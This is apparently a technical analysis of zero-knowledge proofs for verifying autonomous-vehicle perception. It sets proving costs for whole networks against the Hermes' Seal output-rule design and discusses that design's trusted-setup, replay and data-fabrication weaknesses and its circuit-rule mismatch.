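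Sumcheck works backwards through the network. It turns a claim about the last layer's output into a claim about the layer before, and continues until the verifier can compare a claim about the inputs and weights with the commitments. This layered method is called GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. In practice, the prover avoids interacting with the verifier by hashing all its earlier messages to get each "random" number. Because each hash depends on those messages, the prover must handle the layers in order.

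### Proving ReLU and pooling

Between convolutions, most image networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is not a sum of products, so it needs other checks. To prove that *y* is the larger of *x* and 0, a circuit can check that

*y* ≥ 0, *y* − *x* ≥ 0 and *y*(*y* − *x*) = 0.

The equation forces *y* to equal either 0 or *x*, and the inequalities exclude the wrong choice. Max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest of several neighbouring values, works in a similar way. The circuit checks that *y* is at least as large as each value and that the product of the differences between *y* and each value is zero.

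Each inequality needs a range check. The stop-sign circuit described earlier does this with binary digits, which is practical for a few comparisons. *Bionetta* (Zakharov, Kurbatov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method takes one constraint per bit, so a ReLU on a 254-bit number takes about 254 constraints. The paper reduces that number with a lookup table. The prover splits the number being checked into chunks of, say, 16 bits and shows that each chunk appears in a table of all possible 16-bit values. One ReLU then takes about 16 lookups, and all the ReLUs share the table.

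A lookup proof can compare two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover has used the values 3, 1 and 3. It counts how often it used each table entry and proves, at a random *X*, that

1/(*X* + 3) + 1/(*X* + 1) + 1/(*X* + 3) = 1/(*X* + 1) + 2/(*X* + 3).

The left side lists the values used, and the right side lists the table entries with their counts. If the prover had used a 7, the left side would contain 1/(*X* + 7), and no term on the right could match it. A table can also hold input-output pairs, so one lookup replaces the computation of a complicated function.

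### Where the time goes

These methods reduce the number of constraints but leave a lot of slow arithmetic. Many provers use numbers about 256 bits long, whereas chips for neural networks are designed for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A 64-bit processor has to split each 256-bit number into four parts, so one multiplication becomes 16 smaller ones, followed by a reduction modulo *p*.

Commitments are also slow. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which a high-end server processor took 463 s to commit to one polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove its value at a point. The VGG16 layer above produces about half as many numbers (133 million) for a full camera frame, so a prover using this method would need nearly four minutes for that layer's output alone.

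The slowest step varies from one prover to another. Xia and colleagues found that sumchecks took 80–85% of the time in one prover and commitments took 56% in another. A third spent up to 44% of its time recalculating the model's intermediate values in the form the proof requires, before much of the cryptography could begin. Speeding up one step may therefore save a lot of time in one prover and hardly any in another.

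### Measured proving times

The published figures cover very different tasks. Sanjaya and colleagues compared their prover, zkComposer, with zkCNN on the same 192-core machine. Bionetta proves a network whose weights are public, which is much easier. ZKTorch keeps the weights secret and supports many kinds of network, including the only object detector in the table. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Islam, Vo and Rane, 2025) uses ezkl to prove the output of a small network that detects deepfakes.

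| Source | Prover and network | Image size | Hardware | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanjaya and colleagues | zkCNN, VGG16 | Not stated | 192 cores | 67.0 s | 2.3 ms |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | zkComposer, VGG16 | Not stated | 192 cores | 20.6 s | 0.8 ms |
| *Bionetta* | Bionetta, ResNet18 | Probably about 32 × 32 | 16 threads | 14.1 s | 15 ms |
| *Bionetta* | Bionetta, MobileNetV2 | 28 × 28 | 16 threads | 24.5 s | 18 ms |
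| Islam and colleagues | ezkl, four-block network | 224 × 224 | Computing cluster | 15 s | 7 s |
| Chen and colleagues | ZKTorch, ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 64 threads, 4 TB of memory | 6,271 s (1.7 hours) | 63 s |
| Chen and colleagues | ZKTorch, RetinaNet | 800 × 800 | 64 threads, 4 TB of memory | 53,052 s (14.7 hours) | 1,171 s (20 minutes) |

Hasan and colleagues cite 20 to 30 s for zkCNN. In tests by Sanjaya and colleagues, zkCNN took 24.6 s for AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier, which is within that range, but 67.0 s for VGG16, which is well above it.

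Judging by the size of its circuit, Bionetta's ResNet18 test almost certainly used a small image. Without lookup tables, the circuit has 12 million constraints, enough for about 47,000 ReLUs at about 254 constraints each. A standard ResNet18 applies ReLU 47,104 times to a 32 × 32 image and 2.3 million times to a 224 × 224 image.

Public weights greatly shorten Bionetta's proving times. If everyone knows a weight, the circuit can treat it as a constant, and multiplying by a constant needs no constraint of its own. Convolutions therefore add no constraints, and almost all the constraints come from ReLU and similar functions. *Bionetta* estimates that secret weights would increase the ResNet18 circuit from 1.16 million constraints to 37.85 million and the proving time to 270 s. A manufacturer that used this method would have to publish its network, and would need a new circuit and new keys whenever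 it changed the weights. The method does not need a server, and an iPhone 14 Pro proved ResNet18 in 13.6 s and MobileNetV2 in 23.0 s.

The choice of tool also matters. On the computer that Bionetta used, zkml took 19 minutes to prove MobileNetV2 and ezkl took four hours.

The deepfake result is hard to interpret because Islam and colleagues give three different times for one proof: 150 ms in their implementation section, 15 s in their results table and about 25 s in their discussion of limitations. The 150 ms figure would be close to what a car needs, but the other two contradict it.

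### From a benchmark to a camera frame

At 13.41 m/s (30 mph), a car travels 276 m in the 20.6 s that zkComposer takes to prove one VGG16 inference, almost eleven times its stopping distance of 25.6 m. The proof would have to be about 154 times faster to fit into the 134 ms left over in the rough time budget above. Proving every result at ten frames a second would require 206 times the throughput of the 192-core machine.

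A set of 206 such machines, with nearly 40,000 cores in total, could keep up with the frames, but each proof would still arrive 20.6 s late.

The gap is even wider if the benchmark used small images. A full camera frame has 2,025 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image and 41 times as many as a 224 × 224 image. Perception software often shrinks the frame first, so the table also includes a frame of 640 × 360 pixels. The table is based on the assumption that proving time is proportional to the number of pixels.

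| Frame to prove | If the VGG16 test used 32 × 32 | If it used 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 640 × 360 | 77 minutes | 95 seconds |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 11.6 hours | 14 minutes |

These are rough estimates and could be too high or too low. They may be too high because the time needed to handle the weights does not depend on the size of the image. Xia and colleagues saw a similar effect when they proved training steps for a language model. Opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 s whether the input had 64 or 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), while opening the commitments to the intermediate values rose from 6.2 s to 54.6 s.

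These figures may be too low because VGG16 only classifies images, and a detector also has to locate objects. Memory is another limit. zkCNN's proof of VGG16 used up to 9.6 GB of memory, and 2,025 times that is about 19 TB, far more than the 756 GB in the test machine. A prover can save memory by handling one part of the network at a time, but this is slower. When Sanjaya and colleagues did this for GPT-2, the proof needed about an eighth of the memory and took twice as long.

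ZKTorch's results suggest that the estimates are plausible in size. Its RetinaNet test used 12.8 times as many pixels as its ResNet-50 test and took 8.5 times as long, though the networks also differ. RetinaNet is closer to what a car would run, and its proof took 14.7 hours for an image with less than a third of the pixels in a full camera frame. Checking the proof took 20 minutes, so a nearby car could not use it in time even if it arrived instantly.

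### Could the gap close?

Provers are improving quickly, and several kinds of improvement could be combined. One is to prove parts of the network in parallel. Adding processor cores to a single proof soon stops helping, because the cores end up waiting for data from memory. Going from 16 threads to 192 reduced zkGPT's proving time only from 160.5 s to 147.7 s.

zkComposer avoids this limit by cutting the network into blocks. The prover runs the whole network, commits to the values at each cut and then proves all the blocks at the same time. Neighbouring blocks share a commitment, which guarantees that the output of one is the input of the next. Two blocks reduced the VGG16 time from 67.0 s to 42.1 s, and five reduced it to 20.6 s. Five was the most that Sanjaya and colleagues could use, because they cut these networks only after pooling layers. They leave other ways of dividing the work to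 future research. Dividing the image itself into tiles might be one, but the slowest part would still set the total time.

Removing redundant checks from the circuit would also speed up proving. General-purpose tools add many of them. For example, one layer may check that a number is below 1,000 when the next layer checks that it is below 500. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a check only when it can show that the remaining checks imply it, since removing a needed check would let a dishonest prover forge a result. The tool reduced proving time by 33.4% on average and by 72.8% at best.

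Graphics processors may already generate proofs fast enough to keep up with the camera frames for some networks. Xia and colleagues list BatchZK at 9.52 proofs a second for a convolutional network, close to the ten a car would need. BatchZK works on many proofs at once, each at a different stage, much as the Sony Honda computer overlaps camera frames. The figure therefore measures throughput, and each proof could still take far longer than a tenth of a second. If so, the system would be useful for auditing many frames but too slow for deciding whether to brake.

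Custom chips could bring larger gains. In the review by Xia and colleagues, the chip design zkSpeed is on average 801 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and another design, NoCap, is 586 times as fast as a 32-core processor. Both speedups exceed the factor of 206 that zkComposer's VGG16 proof would need. But designers measured these gains on general benchmarks, and only three of the twenty designs in the review were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional.

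A large gain on one operation can also have little effect on the whole proof. If an operation takes a share *s* of the original time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole proof becomes

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times faster. A system called Chimera made sumcheck about eight times faster, but the whole proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster because other steps took up most of the time. To make a proof 206 times faster, the steps that do not improve must account for less than 0.5% of the original time. Xia and colleagues found that only one of the twenty designs speeds up the calculation of intermediate values, the step that took up to 44% of the time in one of their tests. If that step stayed the same and everything else became instant, the proof would be only 2.3 times faster.

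Whether known methods could close the gap depends heavily on the image size used in zkComposer's VGG16 test, which the paper does not give. If the best speedup from Xue and colleagues and the full speedup from zkSpeed both applied to zkComposer and multiplied, which is a generous assumption, the proof would be about 2,900 times faster. If the test used a 224 × 224 image, the estimate for a 640 × 360 frame would then fall from 95 s to about 30 ms, which is fast enough. If it used a 32 × 32 image, the same frame would take 1.6 s and a full camera frame would take 14 s.

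Recent results for language models are more encouraging. Xia and colleagues list a commercial prover, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens a second on a single data-centre graphics processor for Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 0.39 s per token (2.6 tokens a second) for a model less than half that size. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication per token, Attestable proves about 1.6 trillion multiplications a second. At that rate, proving the VGG16 layer for a full camera frame would take about 50 ms.

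Attestable may not be as fast on camera images, however. A language model uses each of its billions of weights about once to produce one token, and it creates relatively few intermediate values. The VGG16 layer has only 36,864 weights, but it applies them at two million pixels and produces 133 million new values. A prover can commit to the weights in advance, but it must handle the new values for every frame. A test on a real detector at camera resolution would show how much of its speed Attestable keeps.

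For an audit after the drive, the 192-core machine could make about 4,200 proofs a day at 20.6 s each. That would cover about one in nine of the 36,000 results from an hour's driving. At the speed of ZKTorch's RetinaNet proof, the machine could prove one or two frames a day.

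## How a proof about the outputs works

The circuit in Hermes' Seal contains only a safety rule, so it avoids the computation needed to prove a network. Making a proof took 8 ms in tests by Hasan and colleagues, compared with 20.6 s for zkComposer's proof of VGG16.

In the first case study, two cars are driving on a winding road. The leading car detects a stop sign that vegetation hides from the car behind. The leading car broadcasts the sign's location, with a proof that it is keeping a safe distance from the sign. The car behind can then plan to slow down before its own cameras detect the sign.

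### From a safety rule to a circuit

An enforcing authority, such as a road-safety regulator, writes the rule. In the case study, the rule sets a minimum detection score, such as 0.75, and a minimum distance from the sign, 25.6 m at 30 mph. The authority then turns it into a circuit using Circom, a programming language for writing such circuits.

The authority also has to choose how precisely the circuit represents each value. The factor of 100 that turns 0.75 into 75 is precise enough for a score but too coarse for a position, because a hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 km. A factor of a million would reduce that to about 11 cm. The stop-sign circuit therefore has separate scaling factors for scores, coordinates and the car's heading. The rounding method can also change whether a score passes. A score of 0.749 becomes 75 and passes if the software rounds to the nearest whole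 number, but becomes 74 and fails if it rounds down.

Each comparison must output 1 for yes or 0 for no so that later steps can use the result. One standard method adds a power of two to the difference and reads the leading binary digit. For a score of 78 and a threshold of 75, the circuit calculates 78 − 75 + 128 = 131, which is 10000011 in binary, and the leading 1 means yes. For a score of 60, it calculates 60 − 75 + 128 = 113, which is 01110001, and the leading 0 means no.

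Let *D* be 1 if the score reaches the threshold, and let *F* be 1 if the car is far enough from the sign. The circuit combines them into a public result called SAFE. Written as arithmetic, its logic is

SAFE = 1 − *D* + *DF*.

For a car 40 m from the sign with a score of 78, *D* and *F* are both 1, so SAFE is 1. At 20 m, *F* is 0 and SAFE is 0. The car can still make a valid proof at 20 m, but only for the result 0, and receivers would reject the proof if the car sent it with a 1. The formula also gives 1 whenever *D* is 0, although the paper's wording of the rule gives 0 in that case. The object class requirement is stricter, because no valid proof exists unless the class number is 11, the code for a stop sign.

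### The trusted setup

The authority next creates a proving key for the cars and a verifying key for anyone who receives their messages. In Groth16, both keys depend on a secret number τ, the point at which the receiver tests the prover's polynomials. The setup software encodes 1, τ, τ² and so on as points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add the encoded numbers or multiply them by known constants, but no one knows a practical way to recover τ from the points.

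Write [*n*] for the encoded form of a number *n*. A prover with the polynomial *A*(*x*) = 3 + 2*x* + 5*x*² can calculate

3[1] + 2[τ] + 5[τ²] = [*A*(τ)],

which gives the encoded value of the polynomial at τ without revealing τ.

The receiver also has to check the product *A*(τ)*B*(τ), although it has only the encoded factors. It uses a pairing, a function that takes two encoded numbers and gives an encoded form of their product, which the receiver can compare with other products. Groth explains in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* that a proof in systems of this kind is a set of encoded numbers, which the receiver checks by testing equations between pairings. A Groth16 proof contains only three encoded numbers. According to *On the Size of Pairing-Based Non-interactive Arguments (Groth16)*, eid-privacy's summary of Groth's paper, this size has made Groth16 the most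 widely deployed system of its type, and its users include the cryptocurrency Zcash.

The system is secure only if nobody knows τ. Someone who knew it could choose false values for *A*, *B* and *C* at that point, then solve for the value of *H* that makes *AB* − *C* = *Ht* hold there, even though no suitable polynomial *H* exists. The receiver tests only that point, so it would accept the proof. The authority must therefore destroy τ and the other secret numbers from the setup, which cryptographers call toxic waste. Anyone who obtained them could forge proofs but could not uncover the secret values used in honestly generated proofs.

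The encoded powers of τ used in the setup come from a public file, Powers of Tau, that can be reused for many circuits. The keys are specific to one circuit, so the authority has to issue new ones whenever it changes the rule. Creating them introduces more secret numbers, which would also allow forgery if they leaked.

### What the car reveals

The car fills in the circuit's inputs. Some become part of its message, and the others stay in the car.

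| Subject | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | Object class, latitude and longitude | Detection score, bounding box |
| The car | Required stopping distance, current distance from the sign, SAFE | Speed, heading, latitude and longitude |
| The weather | Cloud, precipitation and fog levels | None |
| Security | Commitment, timestamp, random number for one-time use | Random secret inside the commitment |
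| Number format | Scaling factors | None |

Hasan and colleagues present the case study as hiding the car's exact speed and position, but the public values largely reveal both. The required stopping distance *d* depends on speed through the formula given earlier, which a receiver can solve for *v*:

*v* = *μg*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/(*μg*)) − *t*)

With the example's reaction time and friction, a published distance of 25.6 m implies a speed of 30 mph. The sign's location and the car's distance from it place the car on a circle around the sign, and the road usually crosses that circle at only a few points.

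A revised circuit could keep both distances secret and calculate them itself. It would have to work out the current distance from the two sets of coordinates, which would add some constraints. It would also have to handle the division in the stopping-distance formula. Hasan and colleagues list division among the operations that are awkward in a circuit, but the authority could avoid it here by rewriting the rule as

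2*μg*(*d* − *vt*) ≥ *v*²,

where *d* is now the car's current distance from the sign.

Keeping speed and position private may matter little in practice, because cars that follow the European and American messaging standards already broadcast both. The detection score is probably more sensitive, because a competitor that collected thousands of scores, along with the published distances and weather, could learn a lot about when a manufacturer's detector performs poorly.

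### Proving, signing and broadcasting

Before making a proof, the car calculates every intermediate value in the circuit, including the binary digits for each comparison. It also calculates the commitment, which here covers the score, bounding box, position, speed and heading, so that the authority can audit them later.

The circuit must recalculate the commitment to show that the commitment contains the same score as the proof. A common hash function such as SHA-256 would make the circuit much larger, because it operates on individual bits and each operation needs constraints. Hasan and colleagues instead use Poseidon, a hash function built from additions and multiplications modulo *p*. The car still uses an ordinary hash function for its signature, which it calculates outside the circuit.

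The car then makes the proof and signs it with its own key. The signature covers the commitment, the timestamp and the one-time random number, as well as hashes of the proof, the circuit, the verifying key and the car's certificate. A separate organisation issues the certificate, which links the signing key to that vehicle. The broadcast contains the proof, the public values, the signature and the certificate.

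The receiver rebuilds the signed data from the message and checks the signature. This identifies the sender, so the receiver can discard a message from an unknown source before checking its proof. The receiver then checks the proof using the verifying key and the public values. If either check fails, it discards the message. Otherwise, the design has the receiver treat the contents as "validated truth" and use them to plan its path.

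### Preventing reuse of old messages

A proof remains mathematically valid forever, so an attacker could record one and broadcast it later. For example, after workers remove the temporary stop sign in the evening, an attacker might replay the afternoon's messages to make cars slow down. The receiver prevents this by checking the timestamp. It also remembers the random numbers it has recently received and rejects repeats, which stops replays within the permitted time window.

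Timestamps do not stop a dishonest owner who controls the car's signing key from preparing messages in advance, giving them future timestamps and sending them at the right moment. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it outside their design, suggesting that the receiver could send the car a fresh challenge or rely on attestation from special hardware. A challenge would suit a roadside inspection better than a broadcast to many cars, since each receiver would need its own reply.

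An attacker might also try to reuse a proof for a different rule, for example if the authority issues a pedestrian rule whose public values have the same layout as those of the stop-sign rule. To keep the two rules apart, each commitment and signature includes a four-byte tag. The first byte identifies the application, the second distinguishes a commitment from a signature, and the last two are available for version numbers. The receiver can also tell which rule the proof is about from the circuit hash in the message.

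The stop-sign design seems to allow one car to copy another's proof. The signature covers the proof, but the circuit's inputs do not include the identity of the car that made it. A second car with a valid certificate could take the proof from a message, sign it with its own key and send it as its own. Receivers that already had the original would reject the copy because it repeats the random number, but more distant receivers might accept it. An audit would expose the copying, because the second car would not have the values behind the commitment. Adding the sender's certificate to the public inputs would prevent the copying.

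### How long each step takes

Hasan and colleagues tested three programs on the same computer. SnarkJS is a reference version in JavaScript and WebAssembly, Rapidsnark is an optimised version for ordinary processors, and Rapidsnark-GPU also uses the graphics card. The times are averages, and the last column shows how far a car at 30 mph travels during all three steps.

| Program | Prepare values | Prove | Check | Total | Distance at 30 mph |
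|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidsnark-GPU | 3 ms | 5 ms | 1 ms | 9 ms | 12 cm |
| Rapidsnark | 7 ms | 11 ms | 3 ms | 21 ms | 28 cm |
| SnarkJS | 69 ms | 300 ms | 233 ms | 602 ms | 8.1 m |

The two optimised programs fit easily into the 134 ms left over in the rough time budget for a stop sign. Even if a car's computer were ten times slower than the test machine, the graphics-card version would take about 90 ms. The graphics card might help more on a larger circuit. Hasan and colleagues note that it can make this kind of proof four to ten times faster in ideal conditions, but they saw a speedup of at most two to four times because moving data in and out of memory took up much of the time.

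The figures in the table cover only part of the delay before a receiver can act. The leading car also has to detect the sign beforehand, which takes far longer than the proof, and then sign the message and send it by radio. The receiver then has to check the signature. The figures also exclude the slowest runs and any delay from sharing the processor with perception.

In the sample log from Hasan and colleagues' demonstration code, proving and checking took only about half of the elapsed time. The code uses the slow SnarkJS program to prove a statement about a stop sign with a score of 0.783. Proving took 290 ms and checking took 225 ms, or about 516 ms together, but the log's timestamps show that 1,029 ms passed between the end of the preparation step and the end of the check. Much of the difference may be overhead from starting separate programs and writing files, which a manufacturer could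 largely eliminate. A complete measurement would run from when the detector produces its score to when the other car accepts the message.

### Why the circuit is small

The stop-sign circuit contains two comparisons, a few simple checks and a hash, which probably come to around a thousand constraints. Bionetta's circuit for ResNet18 had 12 million constraints without lookup tables. The size of the stop-sign circuit depends only on the rule, so the proof would take just as long if a manufacturer replaced its detector with one a hundred times larger.

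This is the main reason Hasan and colleagues give for drawing the verification boundary after the network. The measurements support their argument for now, but it will weaken if provers for whole networks become fast enough. The usefulness of the narrower proof depends on how much a receiver can safely conclude from it.

They also argue that the narrow boundary makes the system easier to adopt. A manufacturer does not have to retrain its network or disclose how it works, and competing manufacturers can use the same circuit. Updating the detector would require new keys with Bionetta's method, but does not here.

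The paper proposes that the authority keep a register of verifying keys for "approved model architectures". This seems inconsistent with the stop-sign circuit's independence from the detector's architecture, since the circuit's keys would be the same for every architecture. The register could show which rules the authority had approved, but not which detector a car was using.

The circuit still needs the car to output a class number, a score and a distance. A conventional detector and the software around it can supply these, but the manufacturer of an end-to-end driving model might have to add them or ask for a different rule, perhaps one about the planned path itself. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to planning and control in this way.

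### How complicated the rule can be

Every constraint adds to the proving time, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what an authority can require of a moving car. In their second case study, a rule that scored 16 detections on five test images took 87 ms to prepare and prove on the graphics card, about eleven times as long as the stop-sign rule.

A busy street could require many checks at once. Suppose the authority wanted a check as large as the stop-sign rule for each of 50 tracked objects. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of checks, one proof of all 50 would take 400 ms, about three times the 134 ms available. The actual time would probably be lower, because some of the work would happen only once per proof.

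A circuit also has a fixed size. Ordinary software can loop over the objects present, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the check for each possible object. A circuit for up to 50 objects therefore has the same number of constraints even when only three are present. An authority could issue several versions for different numbers of objects, but it would then have more keys to manage.

Some rules are also hard to express as arithmetic on a short list of numbers. A rule that a car must be at least 25.6 m from a sign is easy to express this way. But checking that the car reports every pedestrian who might step into the road would require comparing its list with a description of the scene from another source.

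### Trusting the authority

In Hasan and colleagues' version, the authority writes the rule, runs the setup, issues the keys and can demand the data behind a commitment. They argue that this is better than leaving the setup to manufacturers, because no company could then secretly influence the keys. They also point out that authorities already issue cryptographic credentials for vehicle identification and messages between vehicles.

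One organisation's mistake or misconduct could undermine every proof. An employee who kept a copy of τ could forge proofs under the stop-sign rule, and no receiver could distinguish them from real ones. The forger would still need a car's signing key and certificate to send them, so the damage would depend on how well other organisations protected those. Manufacturers from different countries may also be reluctant to rely on a single government body.

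Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer two replies. One is to share the setup among several parties. Each participant multiplies τ by its own secret number, working only with the encoded values. The final τ depends on every secret number, so nobody can reconstruct it if at least one participant destroys its number. A regulator, several manufacturers and a consumer group could run such a setup together, and each would need to trust only itself. They would have to repeat the circuit-specific part whenever the rule changed.

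The other reply is to use a different proof system. PLONK can reuse one setup for many circuits, and STARKs need no secret setup at all. Hasan and colleagues did not test these systems, so their timings apply only to Groth16. The alternatives also tend to produce larger proofs, and STARK proofs often take up tens of kilobytes. At 50 kB each and ten messages a second, one car would have to send 4 megabits a second, a serious load on a radio channel that many cars share. Groth16's 128-byte proofs would need only about 10 kilobits a second.

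With either change, someone must still choose the rule. An authority that handled no secrets would still decide whether the threshold should be 0.75 or 0.90, and whether the stopping distance should assume a dry road. But anyone could inspect its decisions, because the circuit can be public.

### Whether a regulator has this role

Hasan and colleagues suggest the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as a possible authority. As of late 2026, neither it nor any other regulator appears to issue circuits or proof keys for perception. NHTSA is still at an early stage of writing the underlying safety requirements. In March 2026 it announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving (NHTSA, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). In July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of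 the standards body SAE to gather data for the first such standards (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The standards were still an objective in the national strategy that the U.S. Department of Transportation announced on 3 September (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

The planned standards are likely to test how the whole car behaves. Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) reports that officials want to define a set of driving skills and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. US law requires such standards to be objective, which would make it easier to turn one into a circuit later. But a track test does not directly provide a rule for each message the car sends on the road.

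The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in June 2026 for a global technical regulation on driverless vehicles. The draft that NHTSA put out for comment required manufacturers to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. It also required them to be able to monitor their vehicles after release. A manufacturer might include proofs about outputs in its evidence, but NHTSA does not mention them in its account of the regulation.

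Giving NHTSA a register of approved keys would also change how the United States regulates cars. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* explains that manufacturers there certify their own compliance with federal standards, and the regulator checks vehicles once they are on the market. If receivers accepted only proofs made with registered keys, a manufacturer would need NHTSA's approval before its cars could take part. Hasan and colleagues allow for a standards body to run the register instead, but it would have to persuade manufacturers to join.

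## What a proof about the outputs leaves unchecked

A car that accepts a message under Hermes' Seal treats the contents as "validated truth" and plans its path around them. But Hasan and colleagues leave attacks on the sensors out of scope and assume that the sending car gives its proof software honest inputs. If a sensor is attacked or the inputs are dishonest, the proof can be valid even though the message is false.

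The table lists failures in pipeline order, from sensor to planned path. For each, it gives the likely result when a car sends a stop-sign proof with a valid signature and a current timestamp.

| Failure | Would a receiver accept the proof? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed or blinded sensor | Yes, if the outputs still satisfy the rule | The circuit contains no sensor data |
| Replaced frame | Yes | The circuit contains no image |
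| Substituted model | Yes | Nothing in the circuit checks which network produced the score |
| Invented detection | Yes | The car supplies the score and the distances itself |
| Missed object | Usually there is no proof to check | A car does not normally report an object that it has not detected |
| Wrong class with high confidence | Yes, if the wrong class is "stop sign" | The circuit checks the class number, not the object |
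| Faulty tracking | Yes | Each proof covers a single moment |
| Bad planning | Yes | The planned path is not an input |

Once the car has made the proof, nobody can change SAFE from 0 to 1 or attach the proof to a different distance. But these protections apply only to numbers that have already entered the circuit, and every failure in the table happens before that point or outside the circuit.

### Sensors, frames and models

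An attack on a sensor can make an honest car send false messages. Suppose someone transmits fake satellite signals that shift a car's estimated position by 50 m. The car detects a real stop sign, calculates the sign's location from its own, and publishes a location that is 50 m off. The class and the score are correct, and the proof is valid. Hasan and colleagues publish the circuit as pseudocode, and none of its checks uses the sign's coordinates, although the location is the information the following car needs most.

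Replacing a frame or a model requires control of the car's software. A fleet operator, for example, might run an older, smaller network to save power. If that network gives a sign a score of 0.80, the proof is as valid as it would be if the approved network had produced the score. Opening the commitment later would not reveal the change, because the commitment covers neither the image nor the model weights.

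The general framework includes a hash of the model architecture as a possible public input, but the stop-sign circuit has no such input. Adding one would achieve little by itself, because a car could publish the hash of the approved model while running a different model.

### Invented detections

A dishonest car can write a score of 0.95 for a sign that does not exist and make a proof from that score, without interfering with its cameras. Hasan and colleagues include this attack in their threat model, where a car claims to see an obstacle "when none exists", and class it as a violation of soundness and of the commitment's binding property. Neither property prevents it. Soundness rules out proofs of false statements, but the statement that 0.95 is at least 0.75 is true. Binding stops the car from changing the score after committing to it, but a car that invented the score has no reason to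 change it.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2024) studies attacks in which a malicious participant sends false data to make objects appear or disappear in another car's view. The attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated cases and could cause hard braking or raise the risk of a collision. The attacked systems combined sensor data or intermediate network values from several cars. Finished detections, like those Hermes' Seal transmits, are easier to invent because each consists of only a few numbers.

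The sender's signature makes a liar traceable, but it does not show that the message was false. Hasan and colleagues bind the signing key to the vehicle's hardware identity, so the owner of a car that sends false messages cannot deny having sent them. This could deter a fleet operator that might lose its licence. But an audit of the commitment would not reveal the lie, because it would find the same invented score of 0.95. Somebody would have to discover it in another way, perhaps from a roadside camera or from a driver who braked for nothing, and by then the false message may have caused an accident. The signature would also implicate the wrong party if a thief had stolen the key, or if the car had sent false data because it received fake satellite signals.

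The other reply is that the proof was only meant to show compliance with a rule. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious perception stack could supply favourable inputs, and they leave proof of execution (evidence that a stated program actually ran on authentic input) to future work. This limit is reasonable for a first design, and an honest manufacturer could use such proofs to show that its cars report only detections that meet the agreed threshold. However, the proofs do not justify treating a message's contents as "validated truth". A receiving car designed with this narrower meaning in mind would treat the message as a signed claim. It might slow down a little and look for the sign, but it could still ignore the message if its own cameras showed a clear road.

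### The written rule and the circuit

A proof can show compliance with a rule only if the circuit matches the rule, and in the stop-sign case study it does not. The written rule returns 1 only if the score reaches the threshold and the car is far enough from the sign. The circuit listing returns 1 if the car is far enough or if the score falls below the threshold. The reason given in a code comment is that a car is "effectively safe" if it has not detected the sign.

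| Score reaches the threshold | Car is far enough away | SAFE under the written rule | SAFE in the circuit listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 1 |

The listing would make sense as a rule of conduct, since a car can hardly be blamed for not keeping its distance from a sign it has not recognised. The written rule makes more sense for a message to other cars, which need to know that there is a sign.

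Because of this difference, a receiver can learn much less from the proof. Both distances are public, so the receiver can already see whether the car is far enough away. If it is, the listing sets SAFE to 1 whatever the score, and the receiver learns nothing about the detection. If the car is too close, SAFE does depend on the score, but it is 0 when the score reaches the threshold and 1 when it does not. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a car could use the proof to show police or road infrastructure that its score is at least 75%. With the circuit in the listing, a car at a safe distance could not show this.

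A car could even announce a stop sign that it had scored at 0. It would enter the class number for a stop sign, a score of 0, any location and two suitable distances. SAFE would then be 1, and the proof would be valid.

An experiment by Vassilev and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote Hermes' Seal, shows how an honest car could end up in the last row of the table. A human driver drove a real car at 25 mph towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person standing in front of it. The average score of the five detectors stayed at about zero until the car was 19 m away, its stopping distance, and reached 0.75 just before the car was 13 m away. If the car had used that average in the listed circuit at 16 m, SAFE would have been 1, whereas the written rule would have given 0. At that distance the car was too close to stop in time and had not yet recognised the sign.

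The published example in the README by Hasan and colleagues is a successful proof for a sign with a score of 0.783. The two versions agree whenever the score is above the threshold, as it is here, so the example doesn't show which version the demonstration code follows. If the code follows the listing, it can be corrected by making the circuit calculate SAFE = *DF* instead of 1 − *D* + *DF*, where *D* is the score check and *F* is the distance check. This still takes only one multiplication.

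A second problem is that nothing in the listing connects the car's speed to the required distance. Hasan and colleagues write that the circuit encodes the stopping-distance formula, but the listing only compares the required distance with the current distance, both of which are public inputs. The car's speed and position are among the secret inputs and are used only in the commitment.

A car travelling at 60 mph needs about 76 m to stop on a dry road, under the same assumptions that give 25.6 m at 30 mph. If its software published 25.6 m by mistake and the car was 40 m from the sign, SAFE would be 1. The weather levels are public inputs too, but the listing does not use them either. If heavy rain lowers the friction coefficient to 0.25, a car at 30 mph needs about 50 m to stop, but the circuit would still accept 25.6 m.

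An audit could find such errors because the authority could open the commitment, read the speed and recalculate the distance. A receiver on the road could not do this, so the circuit would have to calculate both distances, as in the revised version described earlier.

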